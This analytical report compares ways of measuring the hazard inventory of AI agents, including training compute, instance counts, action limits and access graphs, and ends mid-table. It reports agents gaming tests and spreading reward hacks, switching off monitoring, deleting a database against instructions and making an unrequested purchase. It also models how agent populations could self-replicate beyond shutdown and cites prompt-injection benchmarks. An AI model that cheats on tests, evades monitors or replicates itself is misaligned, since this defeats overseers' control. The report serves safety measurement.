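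Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in lighter rules, summarised the essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Better data, fine-tuning and design all improve a model without more training compute, so a small model can beat a large one. *The Limits of Thresholds* gives the example of Llama 3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. Risk then depends on things that compute doesn't measure, such as what the training data contained and where people use the model. The paper also warns that developers may work to stay under the threshold instead of making their models safer.

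Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama but took only about five times as much compute to train, because its developer used 3.5 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. The comparison is still a clear exception to the rule that more compute means more capability.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept a few exceptions because they claim only a correlation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that without some filter, companies would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which many startups would not survive. It also argues that new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Both points seem right for deciding which models to test. But the piece concedes, as Heim and Koessler do, that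 compute is an imperfect proxy, and nobody in this debate claims that training compute sets an upper limit on harm.

### More capability from the same training

The correlation between training compute and capability changes from year to year because developers keep finding methods that reach a given capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the slowest and fastest rates give requirements that differ by a factor of 400 after two years. It would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the fast rate, which is below the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

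Part of the difficulty is that nobody observes progress directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers it by fitting a line:

capability = a × log(F) + b

where F is training compute. The slope a comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Once the slope is fixed, b shows how good a developer's methods are, and its rise over time gives the rate of progress. If the logarithm is to base 10 and b rises by half of a, a developer can reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. The answer depends on which models go into the fit, and the main analysis leaves out distilled ones.

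Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training, but under the European guidelines the provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher. For example, a student with 8 billion parameters might learn from a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student would take 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text would take only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the text is private, the provider has to count both. The total, 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and 1/44 of the compute used to train the teacher. The student would be weaker than its teacher, but its FLOP count would be a poor guide to how much weaker.

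Developers and users can also use more computation when the model runs. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, though something must be able to recognise the right answer. Longer reasoning before each answer also helps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference at run time. The paper also finds that the thresholds in the EU and the revoked American order ignore run-time computation.

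Regulators have to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve if they want it to mark a fixed level of danger, but they have to raise it over time if they want it to mark the most advanced models. The compute behind those models had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. Starting from 10^25, two years of slow algorithmic progress would lower the threshold to about 10^24, while two years of fourfold annual growth would raise it to 1.6 × 10^26. Chlorine thresholds don't need these adjustments, because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine doesn't change.

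### The five tests

Training compute does best on measurability. An error of 30% would be respectable for many industrial inventories, and the evidence exists before the model does. But training compute only partly meets this criterion, because measuring it depends on the developer's figures or a cloud company's records. *The Closing Window* adds that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, small clusters that nobody monitors will be enough to train one.

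Training compute also passes the closure test, though this is little comfort. An accident can't add to the operations already completed in training, and an inspector could add any further training to the count. But the count also stays the same when someone starts more copies of the model or an agent buys more computing for its own task, so it doesn't measure the growth that matters for severity.

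A system can be dangerous without much training compute. The computer that overheated the English reactor in Leveson's account used none. Even among trained models, a narrow one can be dangerous with very little, and the revoked American executive order set its compute threshold for models of biological sequences a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

Running the same model in two places shows the other two failures. Suppose a company runs one copy of Llama 3.1 405B on a machine with no network connection, where a tester reads its answers and then deletes them. It gives another copy administrator rights over a hospital's computers. Both copies have the same weights, the parameters that training produced, and come from the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run. A bad command from the isolated copy is only text on a screen, but the same command from the hospital copy could erase patient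 records or shut down the systems that dispense drugs. The separation test fails because the harm comes from the hospital's systems, which the FLOP count doesn't include.

Capped conversion also fails, because no one could work out a maximum harm per FLOP from the model. For S ≤ k × Q to hold, k would have to cover the worst deployment anyone might ever set up. The resulting bound would be even less useful than Marshall's theoretical ceiling of 3.5 million deaths per tonne of chlorine, which is at least based on a lethal dose.

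Training compute may still help estimate the release fraction. A more capable model can probably use more of what it can reach, so two models with the same permissions may not be equally dangerous. For a ceiling, however, the cautious assumption is that the model could do all the damage its connections allow. This sets the release fraction at 1, so training compute no longer affects the calculation.

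### Energy spent and energy stored

Training compute is closer to the energy a factory uses to make an explosive than to the chemical energy in the explosive itself. Annex XIII allows the energy consumed in training to be used in place of FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, 31 million hours on processors rated at 700 watts comes to about 78 million megajoules, as much as in 17,000 tonnes of TNT. All of that energy left the data centre as heat, so none of it is stored in the weights.

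A developer with better methods can make the same model with fewer FLOP, just as a factory with a better process can make the same explosive with less energy. The saving doesn't make the product safer in either case. Because energy is conserved, the energy that goes into making an explosive, including the energy in its raw materials, at least limits the energy stored in it. No similar law connects the FLOP used to train a model to the harm it can cause.

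## The number of running instances

A model's training compute stays the same whether its developer runs one copy or a hundred thousand. The number of running instances can change within minutes, and more copies can do more at once. If people can agree on what to count, the number of instances is therefore a more natural counterpart than training compute to the tonnes of hazardous material in a tank.

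### What counts as one

*How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it is to count AI agents. Someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then the small agents no longer exist. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

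Arbel and colleagues ask whom the law should hold responsible for an AI system's actions. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human owner or user. "Thick" identity picks out agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. Neither the model nor the instance is a reliable unit for assigning responsibility, because a group of copies may share one goal and copies of the same model may have competing goals. They propose registered companies run by AI systems, with a digital certificate on everything each company does, so that a court could count companies instead of copies.

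Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, need a different unit because they study how populations of agents grow. They count active AI systems, each with its own model, memory, tools and computing budget. A controller and its subagents (the helpers it starts for parts of a task) count as one unit when they act as one system, so the eighteen Claudes are a single unit while they work together. Copying a model's weights doesn't add to the count until the copy is running and can help to add more units.

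That rule can hide a lot of activity. Arbel and colleagues quote the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as saying that it can direct up to 100 subagents. Crawley and Tanaka's rule would count a swarm of that size as one unit, but it contains 101 running copies, each with its own task and context. A hazard inventory should count all 101 because each can make a separate mistake at the same time.

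The number of open sessions is a poor substitute for the number of running instances because a session can stay open while the model does nothing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as saying that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person. At that rate, five open sessions amount to about one active instance. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the 80% as a share of session delays rather than of session time, which would be little help in estimating how many sessions are active.

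If agent-hours count only the time agents spend working, they exclude time spent waiting. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But agent-hours don't measure how many agents run at once. A total of 24 agent-hours could mean one agent working all day or 24 agents working for an hour, and only the larger group can act on 24 things at the same time. The most useful figure for severity is therefore the largest number of copies, including subagents, that can be active at once.

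### How many copies a training cluster can run

The computers that trained a model give a rough idea of how many copies its developer could run as soon as training ends. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, so a cluster that finishes in T seconds performs about 6 × P × D / T operations a second.

Running the finished model takes only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. A copy that produces r tokens a second uses 2 × P × r operations a second. The number of copies is the first speed divided by the second:

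N = (6 × P × D / T) / (2 × P × r) = 3D / (T × r)

The parameter count cancels because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. In the time it takes to train a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same hardware could run 45 trillion tokens through the finished model.

Llama 3.1 405B had about 15 trillion training tokens. If training takes 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, then

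N = 3 × (15 × 10^12) / (7.776 × 10^6 × 50) ≈ 116,000

Meta's 31 million processor-hours, spread over 90 days, would need about 14,000 processors, so each processor would support about eight copies.

The formula assumes that the processors reach the same utilisation when they run the model as when they train it. Utilisation is usually lower when they generate text, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. A drop as large as the one between training stages in the *Thomson* report, from 85% to 35%, would reduce the 116,000 copies to about 48,000.

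The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. For a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3, P is the number of parameters it uses for each token, and P still cancels. But all the parameters have to fit in memory, which leaves less room for each copy's context.

The number of copies that can run also depends on how much they read. An agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes needs about ten times as many forward passes, so only 12,000 copies could run. Storing the results for text the model has already read recovers some of that loss.

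This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then the hardware behind a model released in 2024 could run at least tens of thousands of instances. A developer can exceed that number by renting more computers or letting customers run the model on their own.

### Reported counts

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, on many separate tasks. Pistillo and colleagues take this figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If that many agents worked round the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week, as many as 126,000 people working 40 hours each.

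杨 writes in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from the same month. If those decisions all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

OpenAI's best-known figure is the roughly 10,000 coordinated agents it ran for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues report that the agents generated 130 billion tokens. That is about 41 tokens a second per agent, close to the 50 in the calculation above. OpenAI also reports 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday in its research organisation.

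| Organisation | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | agents doing research and engineering at any one time, August 2026 | about 30,000 |
| Anthropic | hours worked by interactive agents per employee hour, August 2026 | 6 |
| OpenAI | agents on the Navier–Stokes run, for 88 hours | about 10,000 |
| OpenAI | agent workdays per human workday in research, November 2026 | 5.7 |

The first and third rows are both counts of agents, but the hazards differ. An error by one of Anthropic's agents may stay within its own task, whereas OpenAI's agents worked in groups that shared their discoveries, so bad ideas could spread along with good ones.

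All four figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal systems to monitor such measures, but outside access has been limited so far. Pistillo and colleagues point out that readers cannot see most of the key evidence in even the most thorough outside review yet, and that the review ended without a planned check on how much compute went to safety.

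### How harm grows with the number

Harm grows in proportion to the number of instances when each one harms something different. If n instances take part in an accident and each does harm h, the severity is S = n × h. For example, if a shop's fifty complaint-handling instances all misread the same policy, they mislead fifty customers at a time instead of one.

The harm doesn't multiply when all the instances act on the same target. Fifty instances with access to one customer database can delete it only once. Extra instances can still matter if the target is hard to reach, because one may reach it where the others fail.

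Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured how much the extra instances help. They gave agents 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code, writing formal proofs and exploiting a browser. An automatic scorer kept the best result. When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 achieved. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

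μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score and σ the spread. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 increases the second term by only 41%.

Agents that share their findings do better, up to a point. On the browser task, a single agent averaged 3.75 on a 16-point scale and a team of ten averaged 5.40. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. An attacker with 100 agents would probably do best by dividing them into small groups.

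More instances also make accidents more frequent. Suppose each instance has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day. Among 30,000 independent instances, the chance of at least one such failure that day is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or 95%. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that, by the same arithmetic, the more agents search for the best way to do a task, the more likely it is that one finds a loophole that breaks an important rule. This higher frequency doesn't make each accident worse unless the failures happen together.

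### Misconduct that spreads

The share of instances that join in an accident is the release fraction f in the chemical engineer's product. If each of 256 agents has an independent 7% chance of misbehaving, about 18 will misbehave, and rarely more than 30. The number can be much higher if misconduct spreads from one agent to another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to use tricks to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. Some cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

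Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. No submission carried a label. The other agents' cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

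Those two percentages don't prove that the neighbours were the cause, since an especially tempting problem might lead all the agents working on it to cheat. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

Team size alone made almost no difference to how often agents cheated. When the record was empty, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 cheated in teams of seven. Cheating spread only when agents could see each other's work, so an inspector who counted 256 agents would also need to know what they shared with each other.

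Other details of the set-up mattered as well:

- When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached 12% instead of 30%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.
- On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the outbreak didn't last.

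The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every set-up, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

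Agents at Google DeepMind spread a cheat without anyone planting it, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

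The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that shared exploits on a message board during one of the 2026 incidents. Contagion is easy to overestimate in cases like this. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so reading it may have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

None of these experiments gives a value of f that holds for other models or tasks. An inspector who wants a ceiling on the harm has to assume that every instance joins in, so f is 1 and the harm is N × h. That ceiling is valid only if N stays fixed.

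### A population that can grow

Unlike the chlorine in a tank, AI agents can increase their own number by starting more agents. Some recent models can do this as part of their normal work, because their developers trained them to delegate to subagents. Crawley and Tanaka also list several ways an agent could do it without permission, such as stealing the keys to a paid AI service, running a freely available model on hacked computers, or copying its own weights to an outside server.

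Their model of this process compares additions with losses. Over a period of length τ, a population of N units makes one joint attempt to get into more computers, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, the population gains κ new units for each existing one. Meanwhile it loses a fraction μ of its units, for example because someone finds them and shuts them down:

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ × p(N) − μ]

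The population grows if p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If each unit worked alone, its chance of success would not depend on N, so a large population would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as a small one, and there would be no critical size.

Collaboration changes this because more units can search more possibilities. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

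where p_ref is the success rate measured in a test with N_ref units, and β describes how much a larger group helps. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In their main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, while the population needs 20% to sustain itself. With β = 0.035, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4%. The critical size is

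N_crit = 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 16 × 28.9 ≈ 463

A population smaller than 463 shrinks, and a larger one grows. For example, κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1 give the required p_crit of 0.20. With these values, a population of 16 shrinks by 5% per period, while a population of 10,000 succeeds 28% of the time and grows by about 4% per period. Each agent is as capable in the larger population as in the smaller one, so the test of 16 did not reveal the danger. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

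The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and small changes to the inputs move it a long way.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| none | 463 |
| success rate of the 16 agents is 15% instead of 10% | 90 |
| β is twice as large (0.07) | 86 |
| β is half as large (0.0175) | 13,400 |
| the population needs a 30% success rate instead of 20% | 21,000 |

Nobody has measured these inputs for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a toy model and say it doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes but has published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks for groups of at most 16 agents.

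The most doubtful assumption is that useful work increases in proportion to the number of agents. Wang and colleagues found that a single team's results got worse between 64 and 100 agents. If p(N) levels off below p_crit, no population is large enough to take off. However, Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software kept rising up to 1,024 agents. They also cite OpenAI's finding that success on mathematics problems rises with computation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the extra computation went to more agents or to longer reasoning by each one.

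The model also assumes that κ and μ are constant, so a population above the threshold grows forever, whereas real agents would run out of computers to break into. Defenders might also find a large population more easily than a small one.

Even so, the model shows why a count of instances fails the closure test. If 500 agents can start more agents, an inspector who counts them on Monday cannot tell from that count how many there could be by Friday. The same problem ruled out counting the organisms in a released pathogen. The starting number matters more for agents, because a population that starts below the threshold dies out, but above the threshold the starting number does not limit the final size.

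Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually under controlled conditions, measure how the agents' success at breaking into computers changes as their number grows, and repeat this for each new generation of models. This could keep a developer below a threshold, if there is one, but it would not cap the harm from a population that passed it.

### Compute that agents can allocate themselves

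Counting the hardware instead of the agents is one way to restore closure. A cluster with room for 116,000 copies can't run 200,000 at the same speed, however many the agents try to start. Within one cluster, the formula N = 3D / (T × r) therefore gives a ceiling that agents can raise on their own only by running each copy more slowly.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a narrower measure that outsiders could track. They want AI companies to report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without a person's approval. They are mainly concerned with agents that choose their own research directions, but they also note that agents with more resources can start more subagents. In the example above, an agent with discretion over 1% of the training cluster could run about 1,200 more copies of itself.

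This discretionary compute is a better inventory than a count of agents, because it also accounts for agents that haven't been started yet. A company can also set it in advance, much as a fuel store's operator decides how large a tank to install. But Pistillo and colleagues propose disclosing it rather than capping it, and they claim only that such permissions correlate with the severity of an accident. It also covers only the computers that agents are allowed to use, so it leaves out any compute an agent gets by stealing a key to someone else's cloud account. Whether an agent can do that depends on its access.

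### Instances as a multiplier

Apart from growth, the main weakness of an instance count is that, like training compute, it doesn't measure what each instance can affect. A thousand isolated copies can do less damage than one copy with administrator rights over a hospital's computers. The count therefore fails capped conversion and separation for the same reasons training compute does.

An AI accident usually needs at least one running instance, but it may not need more than one. It can also continue after the last instance stops. For example, a program that an agent wrote on Monday can keep deleting files on Tuesday, after the agent has stopped. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the small agents had been gone for months when the FBI arrived.

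Counting running instances is hard for anyone except the operator of the computers, who can do it easily but can still miss some. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. They also quote METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as saying it is plausible that agents inside AI companies could start small "rogue deployments".

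The number of instances is best treated as a multiplier, like the number of tanks on a chemical site. It becomes informative once we know how much damage each instance could do and whether they could all damage the same thing.

### Counting unsupervised actions instead

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes measuring and limiting how many steps an agent can take in a row without a person checking. The more steps it can take, the more outcomes it can bring about, including bad ones. Osogami argues that this limit is easier to enforce than a limit on computation, because it is often unclear where one run of a model ends and the next begins.

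The limit would rise one action at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator can accept sequences of T actions as low-risk. An agent that reaches T would have to stop or consult someone. The developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. Osogami offers the proposal as a baseline for further research and does not claim that it solves the problem of catastrophic risk.

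The evidence would be hard to collect. An agent that can choose from 20 actions at each step has about 6 × 10^128 possible sequences of 99 steps, so testing can cover only a tiny sample. A record of safe operation is also weaker evidence for an agent that looks for unusual combinations of actions than for one that repeats a routine.

An action limit provides better closure than a count of instances, provided it covers agents that work together. Otherwise, an agent near its limit could pass its task to a new agent. Osogami therefore proposes combining the actions of cooperating agents into a single graph and limiting its total size. A central controller could track the graph's size, but without one, agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami acknowledges having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The agents in Vaid's networks come close to that case, because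 they influenced each other just by reading each other's code.

The harm per action has no obvious maximum. Osogami would allow only actions that are individually acceptable under normal conditions, which rules out launching a nuclear weapon. But entering "R" in a flight computer, which is normally harmless, led to a crash near Cali that killed 159 people. The harm per action also depends on what counts as an action. If running a script counts as one, a single action can delete a million files. Osogami suggests counting only steps that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software. This helps if someone also checks what is inside the script.

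Severe harm also does not require a long sequence of actions. A controller can cause it by doing nothing, for example by leaving a dam's gate shut during a flood.

A strict limit would also require a great deal of human attention. If 30,000 agents each make a decision every 80 seconds, they make 375 decisions a second. Requiring a person's approval after every 100 decisions would mean 13,500 approvals an hour. Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 of the transcripts its monitoring systems flag each week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, although engineers also check their own agents' work. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At one decision every 80 seconds, the agent could have taken more than 110 further actions in that time.

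## Access privileges

An agent's access, meaning the accounts, files, networks and machines it can use, determines what each of its actions can affect, even if the number of actions is limited. A list of these resources is closer to a chemical site's stock ledger than training compute or a count of instances is, because it names the things that could be damaged or misused in an accident. Security engineers call the set of resources that a harmful action could affect its *blast radius*, and they try to shrink it before anything goes wrong.

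### Affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, divide access into two parts. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity available to an AI system for affecting the world, such as a working connection to a mail server. A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way. To post on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both a connection to the site and the right to post there. With the connection alone, it can only read.

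They also consider the deployment context, meaning the intended use and the environment. An army might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. The environment is the same, but a malfunction in the targeting system would be far worse.

Stix and colleagues chose these factors because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control over AI, or how much of each would be dangerous. An operator can restrict access without settling that question. For each affordance, the operator should ask whether the task needs it, work out every action the affordance makes possible, and then cut permissions to the minimum. Stix and colleagues would also reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

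Telling a system not to do something is different from denying it permission. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite being told not to modify the code. They also mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask first. Both systems had the access to do the harm, so an inspector would have to count the database and the user's money regardless of the instructions.

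*Granted access* is the set of resources and actions that people have authorised a system to use, including any it has never used. *Reachable access* is everything the system could get to starting from its granted access, authorised or not.

### Nine kinds of resource

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of AI agents and identified nine "capability surfaces", the kinds of resource that an agent may affect through its tools. The last column of the table gives a possible way for an inspector to turn each surface into a count.

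| Surface | What it covers | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | local files and directories | files, and which have backups |
| Shell and processes | running commands and starting programs | machines, and the user rights on each |
| Network | outbound connections and calls to other services | addresses the agent can contact |
| Browser | open sessions and cookies | sites where the user is logged in |
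| Credentials | passwords, tokens and other secrets | accounts that each one opens |
| Cloud resources | rented servers and storage | servers and data the agent can change |
| Code repositories | source code and the systems that build and release it | products and customers that depend on the code |
| Memory stores | documents and notes that the agent consults later | future sessions and agents that read them |
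| Physical actuators | equipment with real-world effects | machines the agent can move |

Some of these surfaces mainly contain valuable things, while others mainly provide access to them. A file of passwords, for example, may have no value in itself but let someone into every account a company has.

Chen and colleagues describe a developer who lets an agent work on a programming project. The agent runs with all of the developer's rights over files, commands and the network, although the developer thinks of the grant as covering only the project. Security engineers call such inherited rights *ambient authority*. Because the agent has them, a malicious text it reads while working could lead it to leak the developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history.

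The alternative is to grant each capability explicitly, for a limited purpose and time, which would also give inspectors a list to read. Such lists are still uncommon in research. Chen and colleagues examined ten agent security benchmarks and found that none measured whether an agent exceeded its declared access, because none included a formal statement of that access.

### Following the links

An inspector can represent access as a graph, with a point for every account, data store and system. An arrow from A to B means that control of A is enough to gain control of B, for example because A holds B's password. The measurement then has three steps:

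1. Mark every point that the operator has granted.
2. Follow the arrows from those points, and from each new point they lead to, until nothing new turns up.
3. Add up the marked points, weighted by their value and by how hard the damage would be to undo.

The weighted total is

Q = Σ v(r) × u(r)

where v(r) is the loss if someone misused resource r as badly as possible, and u(r) is the share of that loss that nobody could reverse. Stopping after the first step gives the granted inventory, and including the second gives the reachable one.

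Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that an agent with permission to read email could use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its office manager's mailbox and calendar. The figures below are invented.

| Resource | How the agent gets there | Loss if misused | Irreversible share | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
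| Calendar | granted | $1,000 | 10% | $100 |
| Mailbox | granted | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 |
| Shared files | password reset through the mailbox | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| Website hosting account | password reset through the mailbox | $15,000 | 20% | $3,000 |
| Customer database | login stored in the hosting account | $300,000 | 90% | $270,000 |
| Payroll service | no route, since a reset also needs a code from the manager's phone | $80,000 | 60% | not counted |

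The granted inventory is $10,100 and the reachable inventory is $303,100, thirty times as much. Nearly all of the reachable inventory is in a database that isn't on the agent's list of permissions. If the hosting account also required a code from the phone, the agent couldn't reach the account or the database, and the total would fall to $30,100. Removing calendar access would reduce the total by only $100.

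The weights require judgement. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several properties that make an action riskier, including scale (how many people or things it touches directly), system dependency (how much else relies on the thing it touches) and reversibility. A firm with good backups could restore a deleted customer database in an afternoon, but it could never undo a leak. The 90% in the table assumes a leak because a ceiling has to reflect the worst misuse of each resource.

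The hazard also depends on whether someone reviews an action before it takes effect. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios to remove this review and tested 20 models on them. The models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had originally handled safely. Permission to send an email should therefore count as a greater hazard than permission to draft one for a person to send.

The graph is only as accurate as the inspector's knowledge of the arrows. A colleague who emails a password to the office manager adds an arrow without reporting it, and undiscovered software flaws create others.

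### Access along a chain of agents

Agents also pass work to other agents, which could make access harder to track. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a design in which access cannot grow as a person gives a task to one agent, which delegates part of it to another, and so on. Every tool call has to pass through a gateway, which is software outside the model that checks the call against a signed record of what each agent may use.

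Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and each agent has a budget, β_max. The gateway deducts from the budget before each action. The *maximal blast radius* of agent pᵢ is the set of resources that are within its permitted scope and that it can still afford:

BR_max(pᵢ) = {r in the scope of pᵢ : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_used(pᵢ)}

Muruaga proves that this set never grows with delegation:

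BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof shows that neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow from parent to sub-agent. The gateway gives a sub-agent only resources that are both in its parent's scope and suitable for its role. The sub-agent's budget is no larger than its parent's, and everything the parent has already spent counts against the sub-agent's budget. The sub-agent can therefore use only resources that its parent could use. The same argument applies to every later agent in the chain.

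Muruaga calculates the scores from a resource's scope (how many people or systems it affects), irreversibility and sensitivity, with default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer record 0.72, an email to an outsider 0.78 and a production database 0.88. Suppose an agent is allowed to use all five, has a budget of 0.90, and has changed one calendar entry. It has 0.76 left, which is enough for a customer record but not for an outside email or the database. By default, Muruaga cuts the budget by 30% at each delegation. A sub-agent would have a budget of 0.63, or 0.49 after subtracting the calendar change, so it could use only the calendar and the shared document. The next agent down could use only the calendar.

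The theorem solves one form of the closure problem, because sub-agents, even together, can't reach any resource that their parent couldn't. It may not limit their combined spending, though, because the proof requires only that each sub-agent's count starts at what its parent has already spent. Ten sub-agents working in parallel could each use the whole remaining budget unless the gateway keeps a single account for all of them.

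The scores also aren't units of harm. A medical device that could kill one patient might score 0.1 for scope, the same as a calendar entry, and the maximum for irreversibility and sensitivity. Its total would be 0.64, lower than a customer record's. To get a ceiling on deaths or costs, an inspector would still have to estimate how much of either each resource could cause.

A list of resources can also miss harm from combined permissions. An agent that may read confidential files and may send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's gateway therefore records earlier actions and blocks any new action that would complete a prohibited combination. A second theorem shows that this works if the list of prohibited combinations is complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of simulated data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

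### How the gateway performed

Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 test instances. For the 609 pairs of tasks and attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. For the InjecAgent benchmark, Muruaga tested whether the gateway's rules would block the attacker's tool.

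| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
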